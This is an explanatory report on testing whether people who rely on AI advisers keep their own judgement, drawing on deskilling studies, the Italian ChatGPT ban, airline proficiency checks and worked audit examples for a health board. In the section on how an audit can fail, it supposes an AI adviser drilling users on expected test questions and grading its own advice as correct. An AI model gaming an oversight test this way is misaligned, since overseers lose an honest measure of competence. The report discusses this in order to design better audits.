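None of these experiments reduced the help gradually, although that is an obvious way to prepare people for its withdrawal. In the arm-movement experiment, people who had physical guidance less and less often remembered the movement better than those who had it often. Researchers could test gradual reduction by giving one group complete solutions at first, then the opening steps, then only a hint, and giving another group the same total amount of help in random order.

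Teachers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the conflict between helping a learner and holding back so that she learns. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) studies how AI assistants handle this dilemma, including when they step in and how much they reveal, and finds that they help too much. An assistant that waits would have to judge whether a user is stuck or just thinking, which is difficult even for a human tutor.

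*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests feedback meant to change users' behaviour by making them more aware of how they use an assistant, and reports that it reduced how much thinking they handed over. The researchers measured this separately from performance on a later unaided test, which matters because people could ask for fewer answers without learning any more, for example by guessing in order to finish quickly.

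### Bans and outages as natural withdrawals

People sometimes lose access to a chatbot without any researcher arranging it. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later. Outages also cut off access for a few hours. These events affect people doing their ordinary jobs, with their usual pay and deadlines, so the stakes are higher than in online experiments.

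The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their activity on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Their method subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Italy:

effect of the ban = (Italy during − Italy before) − (elsewhere during − elsewhere before)

Subtracting the change in other countries' output removes the effect of anything that happened in all the countries at once, such as a public holiday. In the first analysis, Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days after the AI aid was withdrawn, then recovered. In a later analysis of more programmers, output rose briefly among the less experienced, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

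Even a clear fall in output would not show that anyone had lost ability. Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before she had ChatGPT and 15 with it. If she finishes 10 during the ban, her output has fallen by a third, but she is as good as she used to be. If she finishes 8, she has lost the 5 extra tasks that ChatGPT gave her and another 2 that might reflect lost skill. In the notation of the earlier example, the total fall is A − U1, the dependence gap. A researcher who starts counting just before the ban has no measure of U0, her output before ChatGPT, and so cannot separate the two parts.

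The fall in programmers' output after Italy banned ChatGPT may not measure the dependence gap well. Programmers who expect an outage to end by the afternoon can put off the work that ChatGPT makes easier, so their output will drop sharply even if they could have done that work alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing the ban. The recovery in output might therefore mean either that programmers had adjusted to working alone or that they had regained access to ChatGPT.

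To look for lost ability, researchers could compare the output of Italian programmers who used ChatGPT during the ban with their output in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They would need the same comparison for Italian programmers who had never used it, because programmers in other countries still had ChatGPT during the ban. Together, the two comparisons would supply all four numbers in the formula for the change in retained capacity. But GitHub doesn't record who uses ChatGPT, early users probably differed from non-users, and nobody in Italy had used it for more than four months before the ban.

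## What unaided performance says about a principal's judgement

Suppose a minister has consulted an AI adviser on every important decision for two years. Her officials take it away for a week and give her some practice cases, and she decides them worse than she did before she had the adviser. It is tempting to conclude that the adviser gave her bad counsel. The argument for that conclusion has two premises:

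1. Good counsel leaves a principal able to judge.
2. A principal who is able to judge makes good decisions alone.
3. Therefore, the quality of her unaided decisions after a period of counsel shows whether the counsel was good.

Even if both premises are true, they support only half of the conclusion. They imply that a minister with good counsel will decide well alone, so if she decides badly, the counsel was not good. But deciding well alone doesn't show that the counsel was good, because she may have ignored a bad adviser for two years or sharpened her judgement by arguing with it.

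The premise about good counsel is doubtful for advice in general, since a good tax lawyer saves her client money without teaching him any tax law. It is more plausible for a principal, who has to decide when to overrule the advice. *Designing Against Deskilling* suggests that counsel can meet this standard if the AI supports a person's thinking instead of replacing it. In that experiment, learners who received feedback on how they were using their AI assistant did about as well on the unaided test as learners who had never had an assistant.

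The premise about deciding alone has more evidence against it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated how well people solved problems alone and with an AI, and found that these were two distinct abilities. People who were better at working out what others think did better with the AI, but not alone. Distinct abilities can still be correlated, as height and weight are, so a low unaided score may be a warning about how someone uses advice, but it doesn't measure how they use it.

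A high unaided score doesn't guarantee that someone can resist bad advice, either. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify images of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. Half of the students saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the other ten. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Because the students were randomly assigned, some must have followed wrong advice on images they would have classified correctly alone.

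### When a principal can do without the ability

One objection to withdrawal tests is that the aid will always be there, and the standard example is the calculator. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, accepts that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. The objection succeeds when the aid is dependable, its user can recognise an absurd answer, and she still chooses what to calculate. An AI adviser can do plenty of work of this kind for a minister, such as adding up a budget. But a regulator can block the adviser, as Italy's did with ChatGPT, and its developer can change it overnight. Unlike a calculator, the adviser can also recommend what the budget should be for.

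Leaders have also relied on human advisers and books for thousands of years. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech but could still talk about elms because other people knew the difference. Similarly, a minister can act on an epidemic forecast that she could not have produced herself. There is some evidence that AI advice affects people much as human advice does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

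This objection succeeds as long as somebody in the government can still tell when the advice is wrong. Appiah mentions that the US Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars in case an enemy jammed satellite signals. A few sailors who can do it may be enough for a whole fleet. But the objection fails if the minister, her officials and the experts they telephone all consult the same AI, because then nobody is left who can recognise its mistakes. In that case, testing the whole department would be more useful than testing the minister.

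A chatbot isn't part of the mind of someone who uses it well, which answers some philosophers who would say that it makes no sense to test the minister without her adviser. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, and trusts what is written in it without checking. Margondai and colleagues point out that people should not trust a chatbot in this way, since its wrong answers often sound confident. Someone who uses one well consults it without that kind of trust, so the third condition isn't met.

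Studies of people and AI working as a team also give a reason to test the minister alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis, found across 1,955 results that people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.35. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 version of the analysis in which this depended on which partner was better. The pair outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

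Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were much simpler than current chatbots, and results varied widely between studies. Even so, if a minister adds nothing to her adviser's recommendations, or makes them worse, her approval is at best a formality. To find out whether she adds anything, researchers have to compare the pair with the adviser alone, and her unaided ability is one of the best clues to the result. Appiah makes the same point when he writes that "collaboration presupposes competence".

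Taking the adviser away can also create a situation that would never occur. Margondai and colleagues criticise a study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of a set of very difficult medical cases and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The researchers had barred the doctors from using search engines or asking colleagues, which doctors do all the time. The objection is right about tests like this one. Examiners can answer it by removing only the AI adviser and letting the minister keep her staff, her files and her telephone, which is roughly what she would have during an outage. (They would also have to stop the staff from asking the AI on her behalf.)

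Finally, the minister may have given up routine skills and gained better ones. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgement as a finite resource. If this is right, a minister who lets the adviser handle routine decisions may have more judgement left for the hard ones. Appiah cites a study of programmers who spent less time writing code and more time checking it once they had an AI assistant.

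This objection succeeds if someone has measured the better skill and found that it improved, and if that skill did not depend on doing the routine work. A minister who stops reading the raw figures may gradually lose her sense of which figures are implausible. The better skill can also decline more than the routine one, as seemed to happen with the 747 pilots, whose navigation held up less well than their routine hand flying.

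### Abilities a principal needs even if the adviser is always available

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes skills from core human capacities, which include thinking, creating, forming relationships and exercising willpower. People can lose a skill such as basket-weaving without harm, and may use the time they save to learn something else. Ferdman holds that losing a core capacity, however, is always bad because using these capacities well is part of a good life. Appiah has a similar worry, which he calls "constitutive de-skilling". On this view, a minister whose judgement has deteriorated is worse off even if her adviser never makes a mistake. No withdrawal test could confirm or refute this claim about what makes a life go well.

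A principal also has practical reasons to keep some abilities, starting with the ability to set her own aims. Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what to want from checking whether a piece of work is any good. They think only the second ability clearly fades without practice. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) expresses more concern about aims, and identifies the danger as AI systems taking over decisions about what is good or right. Appiah describes how this might happen without anyone noticing, as people learn to frame questions in ways that suit the system and to choose from the replies it offers.

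People probably don't forget how to want things, but a minister could still have firm preferences that all come from her adviser's list of options, without feeling any loss. This would undermine the case for obedient machines. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model learns what the human wants from her orders. If her wants came from an adviser, the robot would mostly learn about the adviser.

Ferdman adds that a skilled person controls when to start an activity, whereas something in the environment triggers a habit. This is awkward for withdrawal tests, because the examiners prompt every decision by handing the minister a problem and asking what she would do about it. In office, much of her job is to notice problems before anyone has written them down, and she could lose that ability while still doing well on every case the examiners give her.

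A principal also has to notice when advice is wrong. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be. Still, the result suggests that expertise gives some protection against bad advice, though far from complete protection, which is a point in favour of testing for expertise.

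Warnings also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes after reading how often it was wrong than after reading how often it was right, although the two figures conveyed the same information. In a later experiment, people who had received a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. The researchers point out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas, but that current laws don't say what competence the overseers need. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 review of 41 government policies that require such oversight. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide it.

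Deciding to stop using an adviser is harder still, because the principal needs to know how well she does with it and how well she would do without it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people scored better on logic problems with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. A user can also fail to notice that the aid is poor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a computer model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before researchers checked it and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors had not recognised this because they see alerts one patient at a time.

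A principal needs access to records as well as good judgement, because no amount of personal skill would have told a doctor what the hospital's records could have. She also needs to be able to stop relying on the AI. *AI as Part of Self* warns of a "Sovereignty Trap", in which taking back independent judgement becomes prohibitively difficult. A withdrawal test gives a rough estimate of that difficulty. Liu and colleagues fear that the same thing could happen to a whole society, as people who have lost the ability and motivation to think for themselves gradually stop taking part in its decisions.

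### Why governing is harder to test than finding polyps

Almost everyone in the withdrawal tests so far was looking for something, flying something or solving a problem with a known answer. A laboratory can usually determine within days whether a suspected polyp is an adenoma, and a busy doctor examines hundreds of patients a year. A minister, by contrast, makes few important decisions. The results of those decisions may take a decade to appear, and people who agree about the results may still disagree about whether the decision was right.

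The small number of decisions would be enough to defeat an ordinary withdrawal test. Suppose 70% of a minister's decisions were good before she had an adviser, and only 60% are good without it two years later. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this fall would take

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353 decisions

in each phase. If she makes 20 important decisions a year, each phase would last nearly 18 years. Examiners therefore have to use practice cases, and hope that she treats them as she would treat real ones.

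Slow results also make it harder for the minister to learn when to trust her adviser. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments on people with AI advisers. When the AI explained its advice, the pair tended to do better than either partner alone if people later found out whether the advice had been right, and worse than the better partner if they never found out. This comparison is across studies, so other differences between them may explain it. But a minister is usually in the second situation, because she hears a fluent explanation now and doesn't see the outcome until after the next election.

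The form of the advice matters too. A doctor can check a box on the screen by looking inside it, whereas the adviser gives the minister a conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This could explain why GPT-4 made little difference in a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Perhaps the doctors could not tell when its answers were right, though the trial didn't test this. If that explanation is right, unaided ability matters more in governing than in colonoscopy, because the minister needs it to check the advice at all. It is also much harder to measure in governing.

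Examiners can still score some parts of a minister's judgement:

| What examiners can score | How they could do it | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Compare the probabilities she gives with what happens | Whether she is forecasting the things that matter |
| Factual diagnosis | Give her old cases whose causes investigators have since established | How she handles causes that experts still dispute |
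| Consistency | Give her the same case twice, months apart and in different words | Whether she is consistently wrong |
| Options considered | Count the workable options she lists before choosing | Whether she chooses well among them |

Assessors can't score a principal's aims, or how much freedom she should give up for a given amount of safety, without putting their own politics into the marking scheme. They can at most check whether her decisions fit the aims she stated beforehand. They also can't observe what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so they may be unable to tell a lucky gamble from a wise decision.

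Wood and Rebera would go further, because they argue that good judgement can't be reduced to rules. If it could, they say, engineers would probably have programmed it into the machines. Their example is a military system that correctly identifies enemy combatants but misses the moral reasons not to attack them. If they are right, a checklist can't capture this kind of judgement.

This is a good argument against relying on checklists, but people can often recognise quality without having rules for it, as the raters did in the essay experiment. A panel of former ministers could compare the reasons a minister gives for her decisions with those she gave two years earlier, without knowing which came first. The members might disagree with each other, and might reward reasoning that was fashionable when they were in office. They would still notice if she had stopped mentioning the people who would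 lose from a policy.

### Two ministers

Imagine a transport minister and a health minister who have each used an AI adviser for two years. Examiners give each of them 100 practice cases without the adviser and compare the scores with those from before she had it. They then give each minister 100 recommendations from the adviser, having altered 20 of them so that they are wrong. These are the invented results:

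| Measure | Transport minister | Health minister |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score before the adviser | 70 | 70 |
| Unaided score after two years | 62 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |

A withdrawal test alone would give reason for concern about the transport minister but not the health minister. Their responses to the recommendations suggest the opposite. In signal detection theory, a wrong recommendation can be the signal to detect, as the tumour was. The transport minister's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. The health minister's is −1.28 − (−1.64), or about 0.4, so the health minister can barely tell sound advice from unsound.

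Suppose each minister makes her own decision whenever she rejects a recommendation, and gets half of those decisions right. The transport minister then makes 76 + 11 = 87 good decisions out of 100. The health minister makes 76 + 3 = 79, one fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation.

The transport minister can find faults in a plan she could not have written, as many people can with the plot of a story. She has forgotten much of the detail of railway finance because her adviser always supplies it, so she loses points when she works alone. But she still asks where a number came from, notices when two parts of a plan don't fit together, and remembers that the last bridge cost twice the estimate. These results would be contradictory if checking took exactly the same reasoning as deciding. Only some errors are obvious to a person who doesn't know the right answer, so how well she checks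 depends on which kind her adviser makes.

The health minister's total score has stayed the same, but how she earns it has changed. Suppose 60 of the practice cases resemble ones she has discussed with her adviser and 40 are new to her. Before she had the adviser, she got 70% of each kind right, which was 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 40. Now she gets 54 of the familiar cases right because she remembers what the adviser concluded about them, and only 16 of the new ones. Her total is still 70, but her score on problems the adviser has never solved for her has fallen from 70% to 40%.

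Experiments show that people carry an adviser's conclusions with them. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute had 199 people classify 60 images, with about half of the people using the biased AI, and then had everyone classify 25 more without it. The people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes. The 2026 paper also mentions a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of doctors unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. The health minister has mostly picked up correct conclusions, so the same process raises her score.

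It is fine to repeat conclusions learned from someone else. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have not studied the evidence. But the health minister can't apply her conclusions to a new case or tell when circumstances have made them out of date. Examiners would miss this if they reused old cases or reported only the total score.

A principal with sound judgement can therefore do worse alone, and one with poor judgement can do as well alone as ever, but an unaided score is still evidence. Suppose 30% of ministers with advisers have lost the ability to judge, and 60% of those ministers score clearly lower when they work alone, compared with 20% of the others. If a minister's score falls, the probability that she has lost the ability rises from 30% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. If it doesn't fall, the probability drops to about 18%. Neither figure would justify sacking or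 clearing her, but a fall would be a good reason to see how she handles bad advice.

Her unaided answers are also the only record of where she goes wrong when she hasn't seen the adviser's answer. A person is useful as a check on an AI because of the knowledge they have and it lacks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, who warned that people working with an AI can lose this knowledge without being aware of it.

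Suppose an AI adviser is wrong on 20% of cases and a minister, working alone, is wrong on 30%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 6% of cases, and she might catch the adviser's mistake on the 14% where it is wrong and she is right. If she is wrong wherever the adviser is wrong, she doesn't know enough to catch any of its mistakes. Her unaided score is 70% either way, so examiners should compare her mistakes with the adviser's, case by case, and check whether the overlap has grown since she started using it.

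## Withdrawal tests as a recurring audit

Most of the withdrawal tests described so far took place only once. A principal who keeps an adviser for ten years needs repeated tests, because she may rely on it more each year and its developer may change how it works. Airlines already test their pilots repeatedly, so aviation is a good example to study.

### What airline pilots must do and what regulators only recommend

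A US airline captain must have completed a proficiency check in her type of aircraft within the past 12 months, and either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months (LegalFix, *Proficiency checks*). Another US rule requires flying experience from the past 90 days (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*). In Britain, an airline's check of normal, abnormal and emergency procedures is valid for six months (UK CAA, *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*).

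These checks cover the whole job, including the use of automation, so a pilot can pass without showing much about how well she flies by hand. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) writes that hand flying is usually a brief part of a larger scenario, that examiners don't consistently assess it separately, and that no rule requires hand-flying practice more often than the annual check. Pilots get little practice on ordinary flights either. At three large airlines, they flew by hand for an average of less than 5 minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

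The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has responded with some rules but mostly with advice. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in hand-flying errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. By the time it issued *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA had added several hand-flown exercises to the training that airlines must give. One is flying without reliable airspeed readings, the emergency that the crew of Air France 447 had not trained for at high altitude. The 2017 alert advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, without scientific evidence for them.

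The fullest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular without the force of law. In it, the FAA tells airlines that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight, and that examiners should evaluate this regularly. The FAA also warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they "may not measure the true underlying skill level". It suggests surprising pilots instead, for example with a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

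The European regulator, EASA, also recommends hand flying without requiring it. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practice with passengers on board and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA asks airlines to monitor their flight data for changes in how precisely pilots fly.

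This monitoring can discourage the practice it is supposed to protect. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Some commented that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear their deviations will show up in the data. About 30% of respondents, representing only about seven airlines, admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand, even though they are responsible for training.

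### Testing pilots before they can practise

First Look is the closest thing in these rules to a recurring withdrawal test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines it as an assessment of chosen flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that training session. It is meant to detect any decline in skills, due partly to the time since the last session.

First Look is part of the Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative way for airlines to train and test their crews. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), airlines choose whether to join, but those that do must send the FAA data every month and a report every year. The FAA can withdraw its approval if they don't provide the required data. According to the FAA's *Evaluation Aspects of AQP*, airlines also keep a database with the pilots' names removed to track average performance over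 time.

First Look measures what pilots have retained between training sessions, but they might use the autopilot during some of the chosen tasks, so it doesn't necessarily show what they could do without automation. An airline could turn First Look into a withdrawal test by including a raw-data approach among the tasks at every session. The airline still wouldn't have a control group of pilots who fly without automation, so it could detect a decline but not prove that automation had caused it.

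### Switching software on and off in a clinic

The Polish clinics in the ACCEPT trial used their polyp-detecting software on randomly chosen days, so they already had most of what a recurring audit needs. A clinic could load a random list of dates into the software so that it switches on and off automatically. Doctors would then keep producing unaided results for as long as the clinic used the software. Keeping each day's setting secret until that morning would prevent staff from booking high-risk patients on the days with software.

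Such an audit would work much better for a group of clinics than for one doctor. The Polish doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in three months, or about 216 a month. At that rate, they would need about four months to do the 825 required to detect a fall of 6 percentage points, leaving aside the allowance for clustering and assuming they already had a baseline of the same size. But each of the 19 doctors did only about 11 a month, so one doctor would need six years.

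Hospitals may already have some of the records. Norwegian doctors report their colonoscopies to a national quality registry called Gastronet, which Pedersen and colleagues used for their trial. It records polyps, the reason for the examination and how well the bowel was cleaned. If doctors also recorded whether the software was on, the registry could track unaided detection across the country. It would be less useful for spotting hurried examinations, because it doesn't record how long the doctor took to withdraw the scope when a patient had a polyp removed or a biopsy taken.

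Medical bodies have begun to treat working with AI as something doctors need to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's 2026 curriculum on using AI safely and effectively, which covers algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use software even when it could help. They also recommend giving priority to trainees and early-career doctors, who benefited from the software while they had it. A hospital that follows this advice should also test those doctors without the software, since they have the most left to learn.

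### Why self-assessment is not enough

Principals may misjudge whether they could still manage alone, so asking them is a poor substitute for a withdrawal test, even though it would be much easier. The Turkish students who had practised with a plain chatbot did not realise that they had learnt less, and the pilots in Gillen's study overestimated how well they could fly on raw data. Principals may find it even harder than pilots to judge themselves, because someone who consults an adviser about every decision never finds out what would have happened if she had decided alone. She also has a reason to be optimistic if admitting a decline could mean losing the adviser.

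A pilot's managers may not know how well she flies by hand either. In the airline survey, every European respondent claimed to know how well their airline's pilots flew by hand, but Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, questioned some of these answers. He also described a senior instructor and examiner who found it difficult to fly straight and level when Advani asked him to switch off the automation.

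People who rely heavily on an aid probably overestimate their unaided performance by more than others do. If so, examiners can't correct self-assessments by subtracting the same amount from everyone's. Examiners can check this by asking each principal to predict her score before every test. The prediction takes a minute, and comparing it with the score identifies people who may be too confident when they decide whether to overrule the adviser.

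### Setting up an audit for a principal

Suppose a twelve-member regional health board divides money between hospitals and is about to adopt an AI adviser. The board as a whole is the principal. A similar twelve-member board in the neighbouring region won't have an adviser for the next two years and agrees to serve as a comparison group.

Examiners first test both boards before either has an adviser. They should do this twice if they can, because a single lucky session would make later results look like a decline. A board that already uses an adviser can no longer get this baseline. It can still start testing now, but it will only learn about changes from that point on.

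The board then decides which abilities it wants to keep. The FAA recommends that airlines list their hand-flown manoeuvres and the tasks, knowledge and skills each involves, and a board can make a similar list. It might keep the ability to forecast demand, find faults in a spending plan and notice which patients would lose out, but leave the arithmetic to the adviser. The board should publish the list before the test so that members who do badly at something can't claim afterwards that they never needed it.

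The examiners need two kinds of test material. One is a set of old cases from other regions whose causes investigators have since established, with names and dates removed. People outside the boards try these cases first so that the examiners can pair cases of similar difficulty and randomly assign one of each pair to the earlier test and the other to the later one. The other kind is forecasting questions, such as whether more than 5% of emergency patients will wait over twelve hours next month. These go out of date, so the examiners write new ones for each session. They give both boards the same questions so that a difficult year affects both.

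The examiners choose the dates at random and tell members on the morning of the test. If members chose the dates, they would probably pick a quiet week or prepare beforehand. As in the minister's test, members lose only the AI.

It is hard to say how often the examiners should do this. Leonidov models pilots' skill after t months without practice as

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where R(0) is the starting level and λ is the rate of forgetting. He assumes that cognitive skills fall by 30% in four months and that the lowest acceptable level is 80% of the start. This gives a λ of about 0.089 per month, so a pilot would reach the limit after about two and a half months. But Leonidov attributes the 30% to the 747 study by Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot in a single session and so could not measure how fast anyone's skill declined. A board might reasonably start with a test every six months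 and change the interval once it has results of its own.

At least once a year, the examiners should test the board on the first day without the adviser and again after a washout period of several weeks. The first result shows how the board would cope with an outage. The second shows how well members do after weeks of working alone, which matters more if the board is thinking of giving up the adviser for good. If the whole board can't go without the adviser for that long, three or four members at a time could.

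### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a member gives an event an 80% chance, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

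A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. If she believes that an event has a probability q but says p, she expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is a penalty for reporting a probability she doesn't believe, and it is zero only when p equals q. A member who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 90% to sound decisive.

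The score alone doesn't show why someone's forecasts got worse. Suppose that, with the adviser, a member gave 80% to ten events, eight of which happened, and 20% to another ten, two of which happened. Her Brier score was 0.16. If, without the adviser, she is just as good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but says 60% and 40% because she feels unsure, her score rises to 0.20. If she still says 80% and 20%, but only six of the first ten events happen and four of the second ten do, her score rises to 0.28.

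Examiners can distinguish these two problems by comparing the probabilities a member gives with how often the events happen. The first, underconfidence, is easy to fix because examiners can show her that she was right more often than she thought. In the second, she has become worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as happens when a radiologist's d′ falls, and reminding her to be more or less confident will not restore that ability.

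### The results for a board of twelve

Suppose each member answers 40 forecasting questions per test. Before adoption, the health board agrees to act if its members' average Brier score worsens by 0.03 or more relative to the comparison board. Since the board starts at 0.18, this would take it more than two-fifths of the way to the score for answering 50% every time. These are the invented results:

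| Unaided test | Board with the adviser | Comparison board | Change compared with the other board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 0.18 | 0.18 | |
| After a year, on the first day without the adviser | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 worse |
| Six weeks later, still without it | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 worse |

The first estimate is (0.22 − 0.18) − (0.17 − 0.18) = 0.05. If the changes in individual members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 on each board, the margin of error for a 95% interval is

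2.07 × 0.06 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.051

The true loss could therefore be from about zero to 0.10. The true change after six weeks could be from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.08. The board seems to have partly recovered during the washout period, but the apparent recovery of 0.02 could easily be luck.

The interval also doesn't account for events that affected a whole board. If the health board's best analyst left during the year, all its members might have done worse as a result. The examiners could avoid this problem by giving the adviser to six of the twelve members, chosen at random, and comparing them with the other six. But the margin of error would grow to about 0.077, and the six without the adviser would still hear its arguments from their colleagues.

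With so few people, the board has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. The table compares two rules, assuming the same margin of error:

| True loss | Chance that the estimate is 0.03 or more | Chance that the interval excludes zero and shows a loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 2.5% |
| 0.03 | 50% | About 20% |
| 0.05 | About 79% | About 48% |

If the board waited for a statistically significant result, it would miss a loss of 0.03 four times out of five. Acting on the estimate alone produces more false alarms, but these do little harm if the first response is minor. The board could therefore change how it uses the adviser after one estimated loss of 0.03 or more, and restrict the adviser only after a second, six months later. Two false alarms in a row would happen about 1% of the time if they were independent. The real rate is higher because an unusually good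 baseline makes every later result look worse, which is another reason to measure the baseline twice.

The examiners could also ask more questions. If most of the variation between members comes from luck on individual questions, 80 questions per test would reduce the margin of error from 0.051 to about 0.04. A longer test would take more of the members' time, though, and they might start guessing towards the end.

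### What to do after a decline

Aviation has a precedent for a mild first response. Under the Advanced Qualification Program, an airline can put a pilot on "special tracking", which means extra training, extra checks or both. A board whose scores have fallen should likewise get more practice and another test before anyone decides it is unfit to govern.

The board could first change the form of the advice, since the chatbot experiments suggest that hints do less harm than answers. The adviser could supply evidence and arguments but withhold its forecast until each member has recorded her own. It could also point out a problem in a spending plan without saying how to fix it. If members adopt the adviser's forecast with little thought for their own, the board could ask them to explain any change.

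Members could also spend a morning each month working on cases without the adviser. They need to find out how each case ended, since practice without feedback may only make them more confident. If neither measure works, the board can make some decisions without the adviser, perhaps one hospital budget in five. This measure has the biggest drawback, because the board gives up good advice on real decisions.

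Suppose the board changes the form of the advice and adds monthly practice, and six months later its loss has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02. The measures may have worked, but part of the improvement is probably regression to the mean, since the board acted after an unusually bad result. The board needs at least one more test before it can be reasonably confident that the measures worked.

### How an audit can fail

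Members may cram before a test and forget the material afterwards. An airline pilot writing in Plane and Pilot says instructors brief crews extensively on most of the manoeuvres they are about to fly, but crews fly the First Look manoeuvres without a briefing. A board can similarly limit preparation by testing members on random dates with unfamiliar cases. The baseline test must be equally unexpected, because if members prepared only for the baseline, their later scores would fall even if their ability had not declined.

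A subtler problem arises if the adviser prepares its users for the test. Suppose the vendor's contract depends on the board's unaided scores. The adviser might drill members on waiting-time forecasts because the examiners always ask about them. Scores would improve while the board's judgement of everything else stayed the same or got worse. The board does want teaching that improves its members' judgement in general. To distinguish such teaching from drilling, examiners should reserve some kinds of case they have never used and compare members' scores on those with their scores on the usual kinds. The vendor should not know which kinds are reserved, and its payment should not depend on scores on the usual kinds.

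The test is also worthless if the adviser writes or grades it. The adviser would probably treat its own advice as the right answer, so a member who had absorbed that advice would score well even where it was wrong. The radiology reports from Beijing had a similar weakness, because the senior doctors who corrected them had seen the same AI marks as the juniors. Examiners can avoid this by scoring forecasts against what happened and old cases against established causes. If people have to grade written answers, they should work for neither the board nor the vendor and should not know which answers came from which test.

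A completely independent audit may be too expensive for a small board. Airlines train and check their crews with their own instructors and evaluators, but the FAA approves the program and sees the data. A national audit office could use a similar arrangement for health boards by writing the cases, letting each board run its own sessions, and marking a random sample of the answers.

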